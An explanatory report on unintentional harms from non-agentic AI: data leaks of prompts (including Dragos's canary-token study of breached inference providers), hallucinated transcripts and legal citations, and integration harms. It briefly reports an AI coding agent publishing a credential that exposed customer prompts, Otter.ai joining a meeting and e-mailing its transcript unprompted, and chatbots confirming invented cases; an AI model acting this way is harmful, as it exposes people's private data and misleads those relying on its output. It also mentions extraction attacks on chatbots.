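# How AI systems that do not act on their own cause harm in use

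## What is a non-agentic AI system, and how can it cause harm?

A non-agentic AI system returns an output, such as an answer, a transcript, a number or a name, and takes no further action. A person or a fixed procedure then uses that output. An AI agent, by contrast, chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools, such as sending messages or changing files, to reach a goal. Non-agentic systems cause harm largely through the way people and organisations use them, though they can look harmless because somebody else always takes the next step.

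Four familiar products fit the definition. A chatbot answers a question about a rash, and the user decides whether to see a doctor. A speech-to-text tool transcribes a recorded interview, and a reporter quotes the transcript. A risk-scoring tool estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again, and a judge considers the score when setting bail. A face-matching program compares a still from a shop camera with a police database and returns a likely name, and an officer makes the arrest.

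Sometimes a system's output takes effect without anyone exercising judgement. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes an Arkansas programme that provided home care to people with disabilities. An algorithm used the answers from a health questionnaire to calculate how many hours of care each person would get. The algorithm only produced a number, which the programme's procedure turned into more or fewer hours of help.

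### Agency comes in degrees

There is no agreed line between these systems and agents. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found that even the leading companies define agents differently. OpenAI defines them mainly by their ability to accomplish tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic focuses on whether a language model directs its own process and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree along five dimensions, including autonomy and interaction with an environment.

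In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) call an environment "mediated" when a system can influence the outside world only through people, who must interpret its output, decide and act. This describes an AI financial adviser that recommends a trade or a program that suggests a diagnosis, but not a system that executes the trade or administers the treatment through a connected device. The paper rates both autonomy and efficacy, meaning causal effect on the environment, from 0 to 5. It gives ChatGPT-3.5, a plain chatbot from 2022, a 2 on each, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools a 3 on each. By this measure, a chatbot without tools already has some agency and differs from a system with tools only in degree.

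Sorting real products into agents and non-agents requires a cut-off. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes only products that, among other things, can reliably make at least three tool calls on their own, have write access to a computer and can choose their tools. It excludes chatbots that only search the web from its class of browser agents because they mostly retrieve and summarise.

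The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, includes a cruder, three-level scale of autonomy. In its *CSETv1 Charts*, the lowest level covers systems that suggest something to a human, who then actively chooses whether to proceed. This is close to the definition above but narrower. The Arkansas algorithm only made calculations, but it would probably be classed at the highest level because no human oversaw each one.

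Products can also become more agentic as their makers add features. Otter.ai is a transcription tool, and transcription by itself is about as non-agentic as AI gets. But the legal scholar Scassa points out in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that Otter.ai can also scan a user's calendar, join the meetings it finds there and share the transcript with the other participants without direct intervention by the user. Joining meetings and sharing transcripts are small actions in the world.

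### Who stands around the system

This report distinguishes four parties. The developer builds the model or the product. The deployer uses it in its own work or offers it to customers. The user operates it or reads its output. The affected person bears the consequences, and may never have used the system or known it existed.

One company can fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does when it both builds ChatGPT and offers it to the public. In other cases, a different party fills each role. NarxCare, for example, is an American tool that uses prescription records to give each patient a risk score for opioid misuse and overdose. A software company develops it. If a hospital makes it part of its prescribing routine, the hospital is the deployer, the doctor who reads the score is the user, and the patient who is prescribed or refused painkillers is the affected person.

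NarxCare also shows the importance of deployment context, meaning the people, data, rules, workload and procedures around a system in use. Its maker says the score should inform decisions, not automate them. But many states require doctors by law to consult the programme before they prescribe controlled drugs, and in some states, Hoffmann notes, police can look at the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences therefore rely heavily on the score, and some patients with chronic pain struggle to get medicine they need. The same software would influence doctors much less in a clinic where those laws didn't apply.

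### From output to harm

Hoffmann, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, uses the term "chain of harm" for the series of events from the deployment of an AI system to the harmful outcome. In the Arkansas case the chain was short. The state adopted the algorithm, the algorithm mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, the programme applied the wrong totals, and people whose needs had not changed lost hours of care. Neither the agency nor the vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

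Hoffmann closely read incident reports and derived six mechanisms that drive such chains. Three of them involve someone who means to do harm. In harm by design, the developer builds the system for a harmful purpose, as with apps that make fake nude images of real people. In misuse, the user has a harmful purpose but the developer did not, as when criminals write phishing messages with a general chatbot. In attacks on AI systems, an outsider subverts the system, for instance with prompts that make a chatbot disclose personal details from its training data.

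The other three mechanisms are unintentional:

- **AI failures.** The system makes an error, malfunctions, gets worse over time or produces biased output. The Arkansas algorithm belongs here.
- **Failures of human oversight.** A person is supposed to catch the system's mistakes and does not. A testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had sat an English test on behalf of UK visa applicants. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious, an absurd proportion, and human reviewers still confirmed more than half of the flagged tests as invalid. The government cancelled visas on the strength of those results.
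- **Integration harm.** The system works as intended, and its use in a particular setting does damage anyway. Starbucks adopted scheduling software that fitted staff shifts to predicted customer traffic. It did that job, and employees got erratic hours at short notice.

Hoffmann says that several of the listed mechanisms can operate at once, and that intention is a spectrum, with a good deal of negligence and recklessness in the middle. When the evidence left intent unclear, Hoffmann generally assumed there was none, but this was a convention for sorting cases, not a finding about the companies.

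The harms discussed here are unintentional, and everyone involved may be trying to do an ordinary job. Deliberate misuse, such as fraud with a cloned voice, is excluded because it starts with someone who intends to harm a victim.

### Where leaked data fits

Data exposure does not clearly fit any of the three unintentional mechanisms. Hoffmann's scheme covers the extraction of sensitive information only as a kind of attack, but many leaks involve no attacker and can happen while the AI model works perfectly. For example, a vendor might store recordings for longer than anyone at the hospital realised, or a former employee might stay on a mailing list.

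An earlier CSET paper, *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), explains part of the gap. It counts a harm as an AI harm only when the harm is directly linked to the AI's behaviour; the presence of AI in the system is not enough. One example is a driverless metro train that hit a wall in Delhi in 2017 because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check. The train ran on AI, but the AI had nothing to do with the crash. A leaked archive of recordings seems similar, since the speech model worked as it should and the leak happened because someone left the archive open.

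A leak can also be counted as harm from the AI system. Hoffmann and Frase's test is whether the harm would have happened without the system, and without a transcription tool there would often be no recording to leak. They also list infringement of privacy as a possible kind of harm, although their taxonomy for the AI Incident Database does not record it as a separate category. One could also stretch integration harm to cover leaks. The practical reason for a separate heading is that the remedies differ, since deletion dates and access rights protect a recording, while a more accurate model or a more careful reader does not.

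With that addition, the unintentional harms of non-agentic systems fall into three categories. In data exposure, private information that someone gave the system reaches people who should not have it. In unreviewed output, the system produces something false and nobody catches it before use, so the harm results from both an AI failure and a failure of human oversight. In integration harm, the system does what its developer designed it to do, but in a setting or for people it does not suit.

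### One hospital tool, three failures

In a hypothetical example, a hospital buys a transcription tool for its doctors. A doctor records an appointment, and the audio goes to the vendor's servers, where a speech-to-text model transcribes it. The doctor is supposed to read, correct and approve the transcript before it enters the patient's record. The tool never orders a test or changes a prescription. The vendor is the developer, the hospital is the deployer, the doctor is the user and the patient is the affected person.

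The first risk comes from storing the recordings. Policy Options (2026) reports that at Sunnybrook, a Canadian hospital that uses such a tool, recordings of doctors and patients are stored for 30 days and then securely destroyed, and that patients who consent also agree to let their data be used to train the AI model. Suppose our imaginary vendor also keeps recordings for 30 days, and during that time an employee changes a setting so that anyone with the web address can open the folder. A stranger then listens to a patient describe a miscarriage. This harm comes from how the recording was stored, and it can happen even if every word of the transcript is correct.

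*IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), from the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, describes a real case that also did not depend on a faulty transcript. A physician left a hospital in June 2023, but nobody removed his personal e-mail address from the invitation to a regular meeting about liver patients. In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai on his own device. The tool found the meeting in his calendar, joined it, recorded a discussion of seven patients, and e-mailed a summary and access to the transcript to a list of 65 people, including him. The case is only partly non-agentic because the tool joined the meeting and sent the e-mail by itself, but an old address on the invitation and a meeting that nobody screened would put any recording at risk.

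In the second failure, the patient stops talking to look for a pill bottle, and the model adds a sentence to the transcript that nobody spoke, stating that she stopped taking her blood thinner last week. The doctor is running late and approves the transcript without reading it. A month later, a colleague relies on the record and changes the patient's treatment.

Speech-to-text models do invent sentences like this. In April and May 2023, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short audio segments through Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, for their paper *Careless Whisper* (2024). Invented text tended to change between runs, so they compared repeated runs to find suspect passages, then checked those by hand. They confirmed inventions in 187 segments, or 1.4%. When one speaker said only a few words about bread and peanut butter, the first run added an instruction to combine softened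 butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added an egg wash. The team judged 38% of the inventions harmful, including some that contained invented facts about a person's health.

The segments averaged ten seconds, so a twenty-minute appointment would contain more than a hundred of them, and a rate near 1% would mean about one affected segment per appointment. The 2023 figure does not directly apply to a current hospital product, which may use a different model with extra filters. But Whisper is still widely used, and according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), it still produces sentences from audio that contains no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Barański and colleagues in which a large version of the model returned text for 40.3% of such clips. This stress test used only recordings without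 speech, so it does not measure the error rate in a consultation, but it does show that a model of this kind can invent text when nobody is speaking.

In the third failure, the hospital is pleased with the tool and extends it to the stroke ward. Many patients there have aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. They speak with long pauses and broken-off words, and neither the vendor nor the hospital has tested the tool on speech like theirs.

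Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, measured what such patients might get. They compared six commercial services on speakers with and without aphasia, using the word error rate:

WER = (S + I + D) / N

Here S is the number of words the service replaced, I the number it inserted, D the number it dropped, and N the number the person said. All six services did worse on aphasic speech, by 6 to 10 percentage points. The best service's error rate rose from 6% to 12%, and the worst's from 9% to 17%. The transcripts date from October 2023, and at least one provider has replaced its model since, so the size of the gap today is uncertain. The measure also treats all words alike, so five invented words about a drug count as much as five stray "ums".

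This is arguably either an unsuitable setting or an AI failure, since Hoffmann counts biased output as a failure of the AI. The classification depends largely on what the developer promised. If the developer sold the tool for ordinary conversation, the mistake was mainly the hospital's decision to use it on the stroke ward.

These failures can also occur together in a single appointment. Koenecke and colleagues found more invented text for people whose speech contains longer silences, so a false sentence is most likely to appear on the stroke ward. Aphasia often impairs writing as well as speech, so the patient may struggle to tell anyone that the record is wrong.

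## How does information given to an AI product reach people who should not see it?

A prompt is anything a user gives to a generative AI system, whether typed text, a file or a recording. Most prompts leave the user's computer because large models need more hardware than most people own, and several companies may handle a single prompt before the answer comes back. Encryption protects the prompt as it travels between those companies, but each one normally has to decrypt it to process it or pass it on. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Dragos*, a German report on leaks at AI companies, that every company on the route sees the full prompt and answer.

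### The route of a prompt

An insurance clerk who pastes a customer's medical claim into a chat app for a summary discloses it to an outside company, perhaps against the insurer's rules, even if the software works correctly. Samsung had this problem in the spring of 2023. According to Korean press reports, within about three weeks of its chip division allowing ChatGPT, employees had pasted in source code twice and the text of a recorded meeting once. In May, Samsung banned generative AI tools on company devices. No public evidence shows that an outsider read the material, but it was on OpenAI's servers and Samsung could not get it back.

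The app's maker can read what the clerk typed, and it usually keeps the chat so that the clerk can return to it. Many apps have no model of their own and send the prompt to a router, a service such as OpenRouter that takes requests for many different models and forwards each one to a company that runs the right model. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that OpenRouter keeps files uploaded through its Files API until the user deletes them or closes the account. OpenRouter's staff may open those files to investigate violations, answer legal demands or give support. OpenRouter also says, in a privacy policy clause that ConductAtlas reproduces, that it does not control and is not responsible for how the models behind it handle users' inputs.

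Some organisations instead run their own gateway, using software such as LiteLLM. A gateway holds the keys to every model the organisation uses, which makes it an attractive target for intruders. Microsoft (2026) described an attack in which an intruder took over a LiteLLM gateway and searched it for model providers' keys, the gateway's master key, passwords and database connection details. The intruder was looking for credentials rather than conversations, but someone with a database's connection details may also be able to read the prompts stored in it.

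The prompt then reaches the inference provider, the company that runs the model on its servers. That company may log the prompt for debugging or to detect abuse, and its engineers may copy some prompts into a test set. Retention means how long these copies last and who holds them. Depending on the terms, the provider or the model's developer may also train a later model on the text. An outsider can sometimes get a model to repeat personal details from its training data, as Hoffmann's example of an attack on a chatbot showed. The clerk can also create another copy by sharing the chat through a link.

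### How Dragos traced leaked prompts

A customer can rarely see what happens to a prompt after it leaves the first company that receives it. Dragos, a firm that specialises in the security of industrial systems, found a way to observe some of this. Moore (2026) reported the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks*. From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing unique fake secrets such as passwords, web addresses and keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Security researchers call this kind of bait a canary token.

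KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* gives a detailed account of the method, which worked like this:

1. The team created a secret that existed nowhere else and put it in one prompt. It recorded the model, the router and the privacy setting for that prompt.
2. The AWS keys really worked, but they opened empty accounts that logged every action.
3. When somebody tried a key or opened a web address, the team saw the time and the network address the attempt came from.
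4. The team looked up the secret in its records and knew which prompt somebody had read.

This identifies the prompt, but several companies may have handled it. To find out which, Dragos added the address of an image on its own server to the prompt, so that every system that fetched the image revealed its network address. Dragos also sent slightly broken requests to trigger error messages. Each router wrapped the next company's error message inside its own, so the nested messages showed the chain of companies. Dragos traced about two thousand routes this way, and several hundred of them included a system it could not identify.

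Attackers broke into at least three inference providers, the first by mid-July, and none knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, Dragos sent a couple of hundred AWS keys to one provider during a few short windows in late October, each in a single request, and the attackers stole all of them. Some of the keys were in requests the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos believes, but has not confirmed, that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived. If so, a promise to delete prompts after processing could not have protected these requests.

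The thieves tested some keys within hours, searched the empty accounts for more credentials and tried to add their own users so that they could return. The stolen keys were used in tens of thousands of calls to AWS. Secrets from two of the providers appeared on the same rented server, which suggests that one attacker had breached both. Dragos did not see any real customer's prompt being stolen, but the three providers handled real requests alongside the bait. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports Dragos's view that the attackers almost certainly copied those requests as well.

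Other leaks required no break-in. On one marketplace for AI computing, anyone can sell, and each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. Some sellers, apparently individuals on home internet connections, offered popular models cheaply, logged the requests and read them. One person in France manually entered passwords from two prompts into the login of a Dragos test server. Customers' requests could reach this marketplace without their choosing it, because a separate router was quietly forwarding some of its traffic there. The router's operator told Dragos that it has since stopped.

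Dragos also tested whether companies kept their privacy promises. Many providers offer "zero data retention", meaning they do not routinely store prompts and answers after processing a request. A Chinese AI lab that Dragos did not name opened the secret web addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. It did so for about two-thirds of requests marked as zero retention or "no data collection". Addresses were also opened when Dragos bought access to the lab's models through American companies.

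In one case, somebody posted a secret link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so the full link must have come from a stored copy. KBY Technologies infers that the lab had stored the whole prompt, but a log containing only web addresses would have been enough to supply the link.

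According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (anoni.net community, 2026), the Chinese lab MiniMax said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, including zero-retention requests. The monitoring stored the addresses and automatically visited some of them. MiniMax says it has deleted the addresses and switched the mechanism off on the routes it has confirmed. It also says it found no sign, in the requests it checked, that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

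Cornelißen notes that a large American provider also opened a secret web address more than two months after Dragos had sent it to the provider's search service in a single request. A search service has good reason to open web pages while preparing an answer, but it is hard to see why it would still have the address two months later.

### The response, and what four companies admitted

On 22 November, OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the router had dropped three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, which are providers' entry points for particular models. Dragos had flagged some of these endpoints, and OpenRouter withdrew the status from others as a precaution. It notified all customers who might be affected and is now adapting Dragos's method to run its own tests continuously. It is also checking whether providers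 forward requests to third parties, and wants assurances and validation before it restores any endpoint's status. OpenRouter says the research showed no breach of its own systems. OpenRouter and Dragos each referred to three providers, but neither has named them or said whether they are the same three.

Four companies have described incidents of their own. Their accounts provide evidence from sources other than Dragos and show how much depends on the point at which a prompt leaks. The last column of the table is inferred from what each company reported.

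| Company | What it reported | Would deleting prompts right after processing have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An intruder downloaded samples of customers' prompts that the company had stored for testing | Yes, because there would have been no samples to download |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server and could read requests during processing, from 21 October to 8 November | No |
| Novita | A routing fault sent some requests for MiniMax models on to MiniMax's own service | Only if MiniMax had deleted them too |
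| MiniMax | Its security monitoring stored web addresses from requests and visited some of them | Partly: the log would have been empty, but the visits could still have happened |

The Together AI case is the best documented. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that the samples came mainly from four days in June and July. They were stored in a private online repository, and an AI coding agent published a credential that opened it. The company's scanner detected the credential and staff withdrew it, but an intruder had already used it. The intruder searched the samples for passwords and keys and tested the ones they found. Five of these were Dragos's bait. Together AI is still reviewing whether the samples held sensitive personal data.

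### What the experiment cannot show

Schneier (2026) introduced the Dragos findings on his security blog, in *Privacy Violations in LLMs*, by writing that language models "regularly violate privacy". The experiment shows that prompts leak at several points and that a privacy setting can fail, but it cannot show how regularly this happens.

The difficulty is that an alarm goes off only when somebody uses the bait. Suppose Dragos sends N prompts to a provider, a share p of them gets copied, and somebody tries the secrets in a share q of the copies. Then

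alarms = N × p × q

and Dragos sees only the product. If 1,000 prompts produce ten alarms, thieves may have copied ten prompts and used every secret, or copied all 1,000 and tried one secret in a hundred. A provider with no alarms may be safe, or its intruder may be reading quietly. In the late-October windows every key came back, so both shares were 1. But Dragos presumably recognised those windows by the thefts, in which case they say little about the provider's traffic over the whole five months.

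The method is much better at catching people who want passwords than people who want gossip, because a thief who steals an AWS key has to try it to profit from it. Someone who reads about a stranger's miscarriage doesn't need to click on anything, and a company that trains a model on the text would go undetected too. The experiment therefore understates the problem in these cases. It can also overstate the problem, because security scanners and search tools open links automatically, so a visit to a web address doesn't prove that a human read the prompt.

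The results are also hard to extend to other products. The two million figure counts prompts, not providers or customers. Dragos sent the prompts through the commercial connections that software developers use, often through routers and resellers. A hospital with a direct contract for a transcription tool may face different risks. Outsiders cannot check the three breaches individually while Dragos withholds the names.

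Dragos has a commercial interest here, too. It sells security products and services, including one for securing software supply chains, and Moore tells readers in the article's title that their AI supply chain "needs canaries". Less than two weeks later, todb (2026), in *5 ways to protect your data while using AI*, gave advice on the same leaks on the website of runZero, a security product with a built-in connection to Dragos's platform. These commercial ties are a reason to be more careful with Dragos's general conclusions than with the individual incidents. They do not make the findings false, and Together AI's discovery of the bait in its own stolen data strongly supports the method.

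### Leaks from shared chats, open servers and office files

In 2025, many conversations that users had shared by link turned up in search engines. ChatGPT let users create a link to a conversation, and a tick-box let search engines find it. In July, Fast Company found about 4,500 of these conversations in Google's results, some of them about mental health and other intimate subjects. Many users apparently thought they were only sending a link to a friend. OpenAI removed the option almost immediately. In August, Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Grok's share button created a public web page, and users weren't warned that search engines might list it.

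A shared link can also be dangerous to the person who opens it. In October 2026, OpenAI fixed a flaw in ChatGPT's website that an attacker could trigger by getting someone to open a shared link. There are no known victims. Flaws of this general type are serious because the person opening the link is often already logged in, so a malicious page may be able to use their access to stored chats.

An operator may also forget to lock a server or a storage folder. 302.ai, a platform that offers access to many AI models, had exposed storage in October 2026. The month before, Paganini (2026) reported in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* that researchers at Mysterium VPN had found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed on the open internet. Only 2% of them had HTTP authentication, which requires visitors to log in. The count doesn't show whether anyone stole data, and some of the endpoints may have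 had nothing private behind them. Mysterium, like Dragos, also has a commercial interest in the issue because it sells protection.

Inside an organisation, information may reach a colleague or an AI tool that should not have it. In early 2026 a coding error in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's e-mails and files, let it summarise confidential messages in users' "sent" and "drafts" folders. Employers had labelled these messages and set rules to keep them away from the assistant. Microsoft fixed the error and said it had given nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see. If that is right, the error put protected text into an AI system against employers' instructions, which is less serious than leaking it to a stranger.

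An AI assistant that searches company files can expose documents to the wrong employees even when it has no bugs. It searches everything the user's account can open, which in many companies includes files that nobody remembered to restrict. A salary list might sit unnoticed in a shared folder for years because nobody knows where to look. Once the assistant can search that folder, an employee can find the list by asking an innocent question about pay.

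### Lawful disclosure

Chats can also reach strangers with a court's approval. Technical security doesn't prevent this, because the company itself hands over the data when it has to or sells it when the law allows.

A court can override an AI company's deletion policy. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT's output logs as possible evidence, including chats that users had deleted and that OpenAI would normally have erased within 30 days. The general duty to keep new chats ended that September. In November the judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The people who wrote those chats had no part in the lawsuit. Removing names and addresses helps protect them, but a long conversation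 about someone's job, illness and family can still identify that person.

In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled that a criminal defendant's chats with Anthropic's chatbot Claude were not covered by attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps confidential talks between lawyers and clients out of court. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude to work through his possible defence and later sent the results to his lawyers. Rakoff found that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose users' data to third parties, including the authorities. He also found that sending the documents to the lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

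Rakoff also rejected a claim under the work-product rule, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit, because Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use the chatbot. The result might be different if a lawyer directs the work, or if the person has no lawyer. In the same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a woman who was representing herself hand over her ChatGPT material. The New York ruling therefore does not settle the question for every chat, but a prosecutor may still be able to obtain a confession typed into an ordinary chatbot.

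When an AI company goes bankrupt, its users' chats can be put up for sale. Character.AI, a companion chatbot service that had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. Its assets included users' chats, which were unusually intimate because people had talked to its characters as they might to a friend or partner. TechSpot (2026), in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, reported the states' objection. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to the court's approval. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), states that user data will go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. Adults' chats will therefore pass to a company they did not choose to share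 them with.

### Which safeguards work

Keeping private information out of prompts is the safest option. It protects against every route described above, whether an intruder, a reseller who reads prompts or a court order, because a service cannot reveal what it never received. Getting people to comply is hard. The anoni.net community cites official rules from Taiwan and Hong Kong that forbid government staff to put confidential or personal data into outside AI services, but gives no figures on how many obey. Banning a tool also takes away something employees found useful, and some may switch to a private account that the employer cannot see.

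An organisation that needs AI for sensitive material can run an open model on its own computers. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks that for most teams the effort makes sense only for the most sensitive work. A less drastic option is to buy access directly from the company that runs the model. The data then doesn't pass through the router or the resellers, though the provider can still suffer a breach or share the data.

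Keeping data for less time limits what a thief, a court or a bankruptcy buyer can get. The clearest evidence is Together AI's stolen samples. The copyright case also supports this, because OpenAI said the preservation order did not affect business customers with zero-retention agreements. But retention settings don't protect against someone who reads prompts as they arrive. In two of the three breaches that Dragos found, some of the stolen requests carried a zero-retention flag, which Moore said "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside". Customers also usually have only the provider's word that it deletes their data.

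Access rights determine who can open the copies that remain. After its leak, Together AI introduced credentials that expire quickly or give access to only one thing, and it now checks every proposed code change for exposed credentials. With a narrow, short-lived credential, the intruder would probably have had less time or less data, though nobody has measured how much such changes reduce leaks overall. In the Ontario hospital case, simply taking a former physician's address off the meeting invitation would have kept the transcript from going to him.

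Defaults matter because many people never change a setting. Together AI has made zero retention the default for new accounts. OpenRouter's default still allows providers that may store data, and customers who want to avoid them must set "data collection" to "deny" or request only zero-retention endpoints. Switching off training in the account settings isn't enough, because that excludes providers that train on prompts but not those that keep them. When OpenAI removed the option to make shared chats discoverable, it stopped users from publishing more conversations by mistake, but it could not remove copies that others had already saved. No study cited here compares leak rates before and after a change of default, so the case for private defaults rests on these incidents and on common sense.

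Of the ways to find leaks, seeded secrets have the best direct evidence. They revealed three breaches that the providers had missed and linked Together AI's intruder to a specific set of stolen prompts. A deployer can do the same on a small scale by occasionally sending a fake record that contains a unique web address and treating any visit to that address as an incident. However, this method detects a leak only after someone has read the prompt, and thieves who learn to expect planted secrets may stop using the keys and links they find.

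## How do false AI outputs end up in court filings, reports and medical records?

Many of the false outputs that people use unchecked are hallucinations, which are false statements, sources or passages that a generative model presents as fact. They are easiest to see in court cases, because opposing lawyers look up each other's sources and judges explain publicly what went wrong.

### Mata v. Avianca

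In 2023, two New York lawyers were representing a man with an injury claim against the airline Avianca. They used ChatGPT for legal research and filed a brief that cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, the two lawyers stood by the cases when the airline's lawyers and the court questioned them, and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

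Those cases reached the court because ChatGPT invented them and the lawyers filed them without finding them in a legal database. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and got the answer yes, but that was not an independent check.

Castel attached one of the fake decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his own ruling as a warning. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the main commercial databases of American law, then both added the full text of *Varghese*, with links to other fake cases. They removed the text within days, but until then a lawyer who looked up the case in either database could have found it.

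### Why a model invents sources

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece of text from patterns in its training data. An American case citation has a rigid format: the parties' names, a volume number, the abbreviated name of the law report series, a page number and a year. This format appears many times in the training data, but an obscure case may appear only once or twice. The model therefore gets the format right and fills in plausible details. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that later training can make this worse by rewarding confident answers and penalising "I don't know".

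AI models should then invent more on obscure subjects, and there is some evidence that they do. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write literature reviews on three psychiatric conditions. It invented 6% of the references on major depression, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. Of the 33 invented references with a DOI, a permanent link that identifies a paper, 21 had a working link to an unrelated article, so checking only that the links opened would not have exposed them.

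Newer models invent fewer sources than the first ones did, but progress has been uneven. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (*Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT's free model and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if its name and reference number belonged to different cases. About 25% of citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false, compared with 1.23% from the best GPT-4o models of mid-2024 and 6.57% from GPT-5.1, from November 2025. GPT-5.1 is a year old, so these figures are weak evidence about the best current models.

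Even a low error rate affects many documents. If each citation is false with probability h, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one false citation in a document = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

where n is the number of citations. For a brief with 20 citations, this gives 22% at the GPT-4o rate and 74% at the GPT-5.1 rate. In practice false citations probably cluster in briefs on obscure points, which would make the share of affected documents smaller. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones, so checking takes longer.

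Search can help prevent false citations. A chatbot with web search, or a legal tool with its own library, first finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, so the model can copy a real citation rather than reconstruct one from memory. But the system can still find the wrong case, misdescribe the right one or fill a gap from memory. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools of this kind hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those rates include misdescriptions of real cases, and the tools have changed since the tests.

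AI products with search still lead to false citations in court. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor in England had cited a nonexistent precedent in the High Court. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the newspaper as understanding that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". The prosecutor may not have chosen to use a chatbot, since search engines now put AI answers above the ordinary results.

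### How many court cases there are

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started the database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem for courts. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 cases, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The quarterly number of cases fell during the year, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter.

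Each entry is a court decision, not a fake citation. Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. He leaves out mere accusations. Fake citations are also missing if nobody noticed them or a lawyer withdrew them before the judge wrote about them. Not every entry involves a punishment, because some courts only issue a warning.

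People without lawyers account for most of the cases. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, reviewed the American entries in October 2026 and counted 885 involving people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list of confirmed and suspected incidents in Britain. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), 64% of the first 100 entries concern people representing themselves and 18% concern lawyers. Lee points out that these figures do not show which group makes more errors, because nobody knows how many filings in each group used AI.

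Charlotin has concluded that hallucinations are not a major problem in courts. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert, and he attributes most of this year's fall to better models and tools. His view is more persuasive because he has built an automatic reference checker, which would give him a commercial reason to exaggerate the problem. A couple of thousand decisions worldwide is few compared with the 633,000 civil cases pending in the American federal courts alone in 2025, a figure given by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

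A much larger study seems to support him. Sobel, Liu and Park looked for invalid case citations in millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), about 6% of citations were defective in every year, and they detected no spike after generative AI arrived. But they also stress how hard it is to tell a hallucination from a typing error at this scale. Among so many ordinary errors, a few extra invented cases in every thousand citations could easily go unnoticed. An invented case also tends to waste more time than a typing error, because a reader can usually still find the real case when the citation is only mistyped.

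The fall during 2026 may also be smaller than it looks, because cases from recent quarters are probably still being added. The database held 2,184 cases in its update of 10 October and gained 150 more by 23 November. Only 117 of its cases date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. The annual number of entries involving American lawyers has still risen, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by mid-October 2026, by Vaquill's count.

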